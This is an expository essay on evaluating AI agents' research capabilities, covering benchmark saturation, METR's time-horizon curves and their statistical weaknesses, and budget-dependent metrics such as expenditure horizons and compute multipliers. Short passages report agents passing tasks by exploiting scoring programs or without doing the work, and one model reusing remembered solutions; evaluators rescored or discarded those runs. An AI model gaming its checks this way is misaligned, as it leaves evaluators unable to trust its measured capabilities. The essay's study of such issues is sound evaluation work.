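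Anthropic has often expressed thresholds as amounts of human work. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 equated a 300-fold speedup of a kernel with 40 hours of expert effort. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with a special set of tools and prompts, but less than half that under the standard setup, which was below the threshold. Thresholds in hours are easy to understand, but readers may wrongly conclude that a model that passes can do any 40-hour job, when a project of the same length with less measurable results might be far beyond it.

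By the time Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 later in 2026, it was less confident in its judgment that the risk from automated research was low, because its most concrete task-based tests had saturated and there were early signs that research was speeding up. Its assessment now relied most on what staff saw when they used the model for their own research.

In its Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, Google DeepMind reported an average normalised score of 1.27 on RE-Bench, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models therefore did better on average than the reference solutions that most experts had failed to match in eight hours. DeepMind still placed the result below its alert threshold, so it evidently didn't regard matching the reference solutions as dangerous in itself.

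### Saturation and the loss of upper bounds

For safety purposes, an easy test is most useful when a model fails it. Suppose automating a research team would require, among many other things, fixing an ordinary bug in a training script. A model that can't fix the bug can't automate the team. Failure therefore puts an upper bound on the model's ability, provided the evaluators made a serious effort to get its best performance.

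Passing doesn't show that a model has a dangerous ability, because a model that fixes the bug may or may not be able to do the rest. Once every new model passes, the test has saturated, so it no longer separates the models from each other and can't show that any of them lacks a dangerous ability. Evaluators then have only a lower bound, which is a list of things the model can certainly do.

Scores can also saturate well below 100%. If a tenth of the questions are broken, scores stop rising at about 90%, and someone who doesn't know about the broken questions may think models still lack an ability. Tests with no formal maximum can saturate too. For example, a kernel can't run faster than the chip allows, so two agents of very different ability may both write kernels that run near that limit.

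Harder tasks don't always restore an upper bound on a model's ability for long. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's November 2026 review of the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, quotes METR's findings on an early version of the model. The model solved "a clear majority" of an internal benchmark of research tasks representing about a month of unpublished academic work, and nearly saturated a long task on which earlier models had solved about half to three quarters. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but described itself as uncertain. It could have drawn a much firmer conclusion if the model had failed the tests.

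### Ways to keep tests informative

Evaluators can write longer and harder tasks, but human baselines make these expensive. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks that take a person 32 hours add up to $2\times50\times32=3200$ hours of specialist work. At $300 an hour, this comes to almost a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. The work also takes months, during which models keep improving, so a benchmark could be near saturation by the time it is finished.

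Evaluators can also keep the type of task but change what agents are compared against. For MLE-Bench Revised, OpenAI replaced saturated or uninformative competitions with ones from 2025 and 2026. It then generated a set of strong solutions with a system that uses extra computing power on each problem, and ranked the agents' ordinary solutions against that set. This leaves room for scores to rise as agents improve, but the scores no longer show how an agent would place among people, because the solutions it is ranked against also come from AI.

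Anthropic took a related approach with a machine-learning problem from biology. The task is to use a small dataset on how well different RNA sequences perform to predict the performance of other sequences and design better ones. The human baseline is unusually large, with 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field, who each had two to three hours. Mythos 5.1's predictions scored above the 90th percentile of this group. Anthropic now also reports how well models predict the best 5% of sequences, and the typical quality of their designs rather than only the best one. These measures separate recent models better, but Anthropic has set no human benchmark for them.

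Evaluators can avoid ceilings by using unsolved problems. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tests agents on open scientific research problems. The answers can't be in the training data, and a success is valuable in itself. But each problem can be used only once, since later models may have seen the solution, so evaluators have to test competing models at about the same time. Failure is also hard to interpret, because an agent that fails at a problem no expert has solved may still be as good as an ordinary researcher. Unsolved problems therefore let evaluators measure higher levels of capability, but they don't restore the upper bound on capability that safety assessments relied on.

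### Which stages of research the tasks cover

Most current tasks consist of writing and changing code, so they cover experiment design better than the other three of Chan and colleagues' four stages of AI research. They cover running experiments only on a small scale. OpenAI notes that good results on its small training run don't demonstrate an ability to design and operate training at the scale of its leading models.

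The debugging test partly covers analysis. Six tasks in that evaluation require the model to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments from past experiments, without being told what to look for. That is closer to real analysis than a task with a visible score, because researchers often have to decide whether a number means anything. In most of the other tasks, the agent can try something, read a number and try again.

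These benchmarks barely test an agent's ability to choose what to work on. An agent in RE-Bench can choose how to speed up a script, but METR decided that the script was worth speeding up. An agent in AI4AI-Bench has more choice because it has to work out which part of a training method is limiting performance, but the method and the measure of success are still fixed. Cunningham and colleagues mention a "lack of taste" as one reason human labour could remain a bottleneck. Taste is difficult to test because a research direction may take months to produce useful results, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the same people and computers had been assigned to another project.

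Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5.1 suggests that the parts of research these tasks leave out matter. In one system card, Anthropic described its best task-based tests as saturated but reported that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff, especially senior staff. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, and outsiders can't check its judgment. If that judgment is right, a model can pass nearly every research task that evaluators know how to score and still be unable to do a researcher's job.

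## Scoring agents by the length of task they can complete

Scores on different research benchmarks have no common unit, so fixing half of a set of bugs can't be directly compared with reproducing half of a paper. METR's time horizon supplies a unit by rating every task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model works. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its estimates, reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

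### From human times to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method, which uses a suite of 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Most of the rest come from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours, and the last seven are the RE-Bench environments. Among these longer tasks, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes a person about an hour, and speeding up a financial simulation by writing custom GPU code takes about eight.

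METR gets these times by hiring professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it calls baseliners, and timing them. The original suite drew on more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it used researchers' estimates.

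Each model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark at the human level. For RE-Bench, that mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Staff also look for attempts that passed by exploiting the scoring program, and rescore them.

METR next fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time $t$:

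$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\ln h-\ln t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

When $t=h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits each model separately, choosing the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely. Many tasks belong to families of similar variants, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. Sixteen variants of one task therefore count as much as four unrelated tasks.

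### What the slope says about reliability

Solving the formula for $p=0.8$ gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80}=h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta=\frac{\ln 4}{\ln(h/t_{80})}$$

METR's report on GPT-5 gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Their ratio is 5.5, so $\beta$ is $1.386/1.701\approx0.81$. With this slope, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) shrink by a factor of about 1.76 each time task length doubles. GPT-5 should succeed on 64% of tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and 36% of tasks twice as long.

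That is a gentle decline. If $\beta$ were 2, a model with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 68 minutes instead of 25. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

A gentle slope can reflect differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length, not just erratic performance by the model. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Differences in difficulty therefore account for much of the slope. A researcher who could tell in advance which tasks the model always solves would find it far more dependable than the 80% horizon suggests.

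Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that reliability is the main problem with current AI. METR responds that the trend looks the same at a stricter standard. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207. Marcus's objection therefore doesn't undermine the measured rate of progress, but he is right that 50% is a low bar for judging how long a task agents can complete.

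### The trend from 2019 to 2026

METR first reported in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. The later version of the paper covers models from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, and gives a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time.

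Kwa and colleagues also read transcripts of failed attempts to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. A year later, OpenAI's o1 did so in 2 of 32. It gave up too early more often than GPT-4 did, although the tasks it failed were also harder.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or an agent could pass without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, using the old estimates for the earliest models. But the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024.

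Although the models hadn't changed, the new suite lowered one GPT-4 estimate by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Anyone comparing an old doubling time with a new one should check that both use the same suite, because a change of tasks could look like an acceleration.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
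|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

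The first five rows are from the January release. METR added Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in May, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

By November, when METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the suite included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When they were asked to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

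### Why the intervals widened

METR calculates the intervals by resampling. In each round, it draws task families from the suite at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task, and refits the curve. The middle 95% of the horizons from thousands of rounds form the interval. If a model fails most long tasks, the point where its success rate drops below half is roughly the same in every round. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so some rounds included few failures from which to estimate that point. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so an upper limit of 66 hours comes from extending the curve past all the data.

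Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that this leaves the apparent acceleration of early 2026 unconfirmed. Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the difference could be a statistical artefact. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who had joined METR by then, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally either. Cotra had forecast in January that the longest time horizon of any model would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but judged that forecast much too conservative after Opus 4.6 came out.

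METR is more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy eight-hour tasks, every model's horizon is too high, and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. But this argument is weaker when newer models' horizons depend on long tasks that older models never came close to solving.

### Errors in the human times

The long tasks also have the least reliable human completion times. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the other 26. In a March 2026 note for METR on its modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry compared repeated attempts with each other and estimates with measured times. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because a task is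 more likely to rank among the longest if error inflated its time. Barry's rough correction reduces Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, although the uncertainty is large enough that there may be no effect.

Another error has the opposite effect. METR estimates how long tasks take people from successful attempts only, so people who worked for a long time and then gave up don't count, and hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

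Suppose the true length of a task is $T=at^k$, where $t$ is METR's figure. The doubling time is so stable because the constant $a$ multiplies every horizon equally and so doesn't affect it. Only $k$ does, by changing a doubling time of $D$ days to $D/k$. If METR overestimated long tasks more than short ones, so that $k$ was 0.8, a doubling time of 131 days would really be 164. This kind of error may explain why horizons doubled about every 70 days when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with estimated repair times. The annotators may have underestimated the easiest tasks most. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out a similar bias in METR's data, because METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners.

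In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the people METR timed are a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. METR says they average about five years of relevant experience, but agrees that they aren't typical of people doing such work in their own jobs. They come to each task with little context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. METR tested how much this matters using issues from its own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the code, and AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted. A two-hour horizon could therefore mean well under half an hour of work for someone who knows the project.

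### Sensitivity to the curve

The shape of the curve matters most for the strongest models. Barry demonstrated this by editing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so when a model occasionally fails one, the fit flattens the whole curve to assign that failure a higher probability. The flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one.

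Until March 2026, METR's software penalized steep slopes, which made the curves too flat. Correcting this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Aigazine reported 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 before the correction. Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve, which changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 in total and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit gave all models the same slope.

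Barry concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve, since estimates from reasonable curves mostly fall within the published intervals. When Barry left out the 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's score fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the difference came from four RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 had improved greatly over Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. So a few tasks can change a model's score by 40% even without cheating.

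*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian estimated how difficulty for AI rises with human time, without assuming the shape of the relationship. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is almost as easy for AI as a 2-minute one. Outside that range, each doubling adds roughly the same difficulty, as METR assumes. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the increase from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within the 2-to-30-minute range. Because doublings of the time horizon don't all represent the same gain in ability, a constant doubling time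 doesn't establish that ability is improving steadily.

### Clean tasks and other fields

METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. Witkin argues that such tasks are too contrived for us to learn much about real work from them. He cites METR's own list of differences, such as that the tasks don't involve other agents and that few have penalties for mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Kwa and colleagues addressed this concern by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both messy and clean tasks. This is some evidence that the trend carries over to real work. But even the messiest of these tasks had an automatic score, so the comparison can't show how fast agents are improving at work that nobody knows how to score.

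In follow-up work, METR found that horizons in other domains also grew exponentially but differed in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a statement such as "the model has a 16-hour horizon" is incomplete unless it names the kind of task.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, reports agents' estimated success rates on real research tasks inside the company. On tasks needing two to four hours of human work, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. For a rough comparison, we can place the two October figures at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's curve through them. This gives a $\beta$ of about 0.66, a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

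In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam adjusts OpenAI's data for ambiguous requests and faulty tools and reaches the same 16 minutes. He gives nine minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from a general capability index are 33 and 41 times longer, and Naam concludes that METR's chart badly misleads people about AI's use in research. Part of the gap probably comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. At 50% success, METR's 16 hours for Mythos Preview is about seven times the 2.2 hours at OpenAI, which is within the 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors' and maintainers' times. But the two figures come from different companies' models, and OpenAI's agents had several more months to improve, so context alone may not explain the whole gap.

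### Why a one-month horizon would not automate a month of research

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, with a good chance of 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued. They chose this length partly because new employees start to become useful after about a month. An agent that could complete month-long tasks might pick up a company's context as a new employee does, which would remove one of the main limits on current agents.

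A model with a one-month horizon would still fail half the time on month-long tasks. If its success rate fell with task length as GPT-5's does, its 80% horizon would be about 30 hours. The month is also how long the work would take someone new to the project. If the ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times held for longer tasks, someone who already knew the project could do the same work in 9 to 33 hours.

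The bigger difference is the kind of work. METR treats a task as one coherent job that people couldn't easily split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks. A researcher's month is usually neither a thousand separate problems nor one job with a fixed goal. Lee notes that in workplaces generally, it may be unclear what needs doing, goals change, and colleagues can disagree about whether the result is good. Like the research benchmarks, METR's tasks leave out the choice of what to work on, so an agent could reach a one-month horizon and still pick poor research questions.

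An AI with a short time horizon could still do a large part of a month's research, because much of that month consists of short tasks. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A time horizon doesn't measure how often each kind of task comes up or how much work it takes to check the results, and how much of the month AI could take over depends on both.

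## Scoring agents when results depend on the budget

An agent's time horizon also depends on how large a budget the evaluator gives it. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute showed this with self-contained hacking tasks. The best models had an 80% horizon of about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. (A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes.) The larger budget also made progress look faster, with a trend in horizons about 60% steeper for models released over the previous year.

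If an agent is still improving when the test stops, its score understates what it can do. A test with a larger budget might also rank agents in a different order.

### What larger budgets change

Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, rather than during training. An agent can use it for one long attempt or several shorter ones. AISI and the security company Irregular found that, from about November 2025, new models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed.

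One reason is that long tasks need more tokens. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, AISI estimates that a simulated network attack called The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

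The effect of the budget varies a lot between benchmarks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five public benchmarks (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
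| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Evaluators already use large budgets on the two software benchmarks, so most of the improvement comes before the usual stopping point. The small gains beyond that point don't mean that agents can do such work with little compute. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual budget, which is small. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

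Part of the gain also comes from extra guesses. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and counted a success if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it didn't. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. Researchers rarely have anyone to tell them whether an answer is correct, so the results without feedback are probably the better guide for research.

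Other experiments found little or no benefit from using more tokens or time. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), agents that used more tokens reliably wrote more code, but the code hardly performed better. The rank correlation between token use and performance was 0.28 for Claude Code and 0.01 for OpenAI's Codex. *Into the Unknown* compared the same agent's work on different open research problems and found no meaningful link between running time and results. That comparison is weaker evidence because agents may run longer on harder problems, which would hide any benefit of the extra time.

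### Score curves and the metrics based on them

Because the effect of spending varies so much, it helps to treat the score as a function of expenditure. Cunningham's July 2026 survey of capability metrics for METR starts from two such functions, where $s_A(x)$ is the score an agent reaches after spending $x$ and $s_H(x)$ is the score a human reaches after spending the same amount. Expenditure can be measured in time, tokens or money, but money makes it easiest to compare agents with people. The inverse function $s^{-1}(\bar s)$ gives the smallest expenditure needed to reach a score $\bar s$.

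Suppose that $x$ is in thousands of dollars and that

$$s_A(x)=4\sqrt{x},\qquad s_H(x)=2x$$

The agent starts fast and slows down, while the human improves steadily. The main metrics in the survey then give these values:

| Metric | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | $s_A(\bar x)$ | 4, at a budget of 1,000 dollars |
| Cost of reaching a fixed score | $s_A^{-1}(\bar s)$ | 1,000 dollars, for a score of 4 |
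| Human cost relative to agent cost | $s_H^{-1}(\bar s)\,/\,s_A^{-1}(\bar s)$ | 2, for a score of 4 |
| Human-equivalent expenditure | $s_H^{-1}(s_A(\bar x))$ | 2,000 dollars, for an agent that spends 1,000 |
| Expenditure horizon | $\sup\{x\ge 0: s_A(x)\ge s_H(x)\}$ | 4,000 dollars |
| Saving relative to a human | $\max_{x\ge0}\{s_H^{-1}(s_A(x))-x\}$ | 1,000 dollars |

The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as the human when both get the same amount. Here the curves cross where $4\sqrt{x}=2x$, which gives $x=4$, or 4,000 dollars. The agent wins by 4 to 2 at 1,000 dollars and loses by 12 to 18 at 9,000 dollars, so an evaluator who tested only one of these budgets would miss the reversal.

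To find the saving, we need the price of the agent's result if a human produced it. A human needs $2\sqrt{x}$ to reach a score of $4\sqrt{x}$, so an agent that spends $x$ saves $2\sqrt{x}-x$. This is largest where

$$\frac{d}{dx}\left(2\sqrt{x}-x\right)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{x}}-1=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=1$$

A company should therefore spend 1,000 dollars on the agent, get a result worth 2,000 dollars of human work, and then switch to people. After that point, each dollar buys more progress from people than from the agent. If the company spends the full 4,000 dollars on the agent, it saves nothing. This reasoning assumes that the agent's improvements don't make it harder for people to find further ones.

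METR's time horizon uses less of this information, because it records only success or failure against one point on the human curve. Human-equivalent expenditure uses the agent's full score, so evaluators can detect differences between models with fewer runs. But this method requires the whole human curve, which is expensive to measure.

Cunningham and a colleague use a model of apple picking to explain why the curves cross, and why an agent that beats a human for $1,000 can't simply be run again for twice the gain. An agent that can reach only the low apples picks them quickly and then runs out, while a slower person with a ladder keeps going. The RE-Bench results fit this pattern, since agents led early and experts overtook them. The model also predicts that a second agent will do worse if another agent has already picked the low apples.

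### METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) applied the idea to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest suits this purpose because progress has been fairly regular and anyone can check a result cheaply. At least one idea from it, an optimizer called Muon, has become widely used elsewhere. (An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training.)

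METR estimated the human curve in two ways. First, two leading contributors recalled how long they had spent on six records. Their times added up to 142 hours for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each record from its code and discussion. These estimates were lower than the contributors', and METR scaled them up to match, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

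Six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, then worked alone, starting from record 78, where training took 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 GPUs and up to $10,000 for model use and experiments over five days. METR's software prompted the agents to continue if they said they were finished too early.

The agents' progress looked greater in their own logs than it was, because training times vary from run to run. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. Even if none were actually faster, random variation with a standard deviation of 0.2% would make the best one look about 0.6% faster. METR therefore took every solution that appeared to be an improvement, plus the top three for each $500 spent, and reran each at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

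Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5%, or a little over a second. GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, and described most of the agents' work as fiddling with settings. METR concluded that autonomous agents had so far had a minimal effect on the speedrun, which people had put roughly $250,000 worth of time into. The study didn't test people working with agents, who might do better than either alone.

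These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Once an agent has stopped improving, its horizon is its total gain multiplied by the human cost of a 1% gain, so a fourfold higher cost makes both horizons about four times as long. At a human cost of $1,000 per 1%, people overtake both agents almost immediately, and the order of the two models reverses. Opus 4.8's horizon of $14,400 is more than METR spent on any run, so it relies on extrapolating the agent's curve. I trust the finding that the newer models made small but real improvements much more than any of the dollar figures.

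Results also depend on the starting point. In earlier runs from record 12, Opus 4.7 openly applied improvements it remembered from later records, and METR discarded those runs. No model showed knowledge of anything after record 78. But an agent had already produced at least one of the records before record 78, so some of the easiest improvements may already have been made.

As The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out, METR's study didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. All three appear in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest to improve the optimizer. Fable 5's best run closed 41% of the gap between the starting point and the human record in 24 hours, and 82% in almost nine days. Sonnet 5 had closed 25% of the gap after 24 hours, compared with 16% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 eventually reached 39% and Sonnet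 5 only 27%, although Sonnet 5's best run was a day shorter. These results have no human cost curve, so they don't give expenditure horizons, but they suggest that METR's figures were soon out of date.

### Agents that beat people at every budget

The expenditure horizon has no finite value if the agent's curve never falls below the human curve. This has already happened on some tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and interpret the results. The model proposes experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model and person, carries them out. Each attempt has 40 hours on one GPU. The human baseline for each of the eight tasks is the best attempt by experts who worked under the same conditions.

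An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against total spending. They couldn't define an expenditure horizon for Opus 5.5 within the budgets they plotted, because it consistently did better than the experts for less money.

Jaffe and Sherburn instead use a compute multiplier, which is the number of GPU hours a human needs to reach a score divided by the number the agent needs. If an expert needs 40 GPU hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This ratio stays finite even when agents are always ahead. However, once a model passes the expert's best score, a direct comparison shows how quickly it reached that score but not how much further it went. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with an earlier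 AI model and convert the result into human units.

The choice of metric also changes the apparent pace of progress. In the same experiments, the compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 3.0 months after December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts doubled only every 14.6 months. Diminishing returns can explain part of this difference. If scores grow with the square root of spending, an agent that scores twice as high as another at every budget can match the other's score at a quarter of the cost. Cost efficiency therefore doubles twice as often as scores do, and the difference is larger when returns diminish faster.

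### Costs that the metrics leave out

Experiments often cost more than the agent that runs them. In METR's study, they made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. *Athanor* (2026) describes a post-training research campaign run by agents, in which GPUs cost 10,800 dollars and the agents' inference made up 9% of the total. An evaluator who counts only inference can therefore get a very different horizon. In the worked example, if experiments make up four fifths of the agent's true cost and the evaluator leaves them out, the agent seems to score $4\sqrt{5x}$ for an expenditure of $x$, and the curves appear to cross at 20,000 dollars instead of 4,000.

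The cost of human work is also hard to measure. METR ignored the speedrun contributors' spending on GPUs, which was only about $3,000 to $4,000 per person across all their records. It also left out time spent thinking and chatting about ideas, which one contributor estimated at about 500 hours, or about 28 hours for each of his 18 records. That is more than the 24 hours that the two contributors reported spending on a typical record. Including this time would raise the estimated cost of human work and lengthen the agents' horizons.

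The compute multiplier counts GPU hours for experiments but not the tokens a model uses to reason, so a model can raise its multiplier by reasoning longer without the extra compute being counted. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 1.29 at the highest setting.

### Dependence on elicitation

A score curve describes a model together with its tools, prompts and instructions. In preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn changed how their software reused text the model had already processed. This cut the tested model's inference cost about fivefold without changing its performance. METR believes its own setup was also inefficient, but expects a cheaper one wouldn't change the horizons much, because the agents had largely stopped improving. On a task where an agent keeps improving, the same saving could lengthen its horizon considerably.

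An agent's score can also depend on whether it spends its budget on one long run or several shorter ones. *Infrathon* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 six tasks on making AI infrastructure more efficient. It compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total GPU time. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks. Opus 5.5 did better with the long run on three tasks and with the shorter runs on the other three, so an evaluator who used only long runs would underestimate it on half the tasks.

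Cunningham adds that an agent may work differently when it knows its budget, just as a person plans differently for a day than for a week. The score halfway through a $10,000 run may therefore be lower than the score of an agent told from the start that it has $5,000. Ideally, evaluators would tell both agents and people their budget and run separate tests at several budgets, although this costs much more than taking all the scores from one run.

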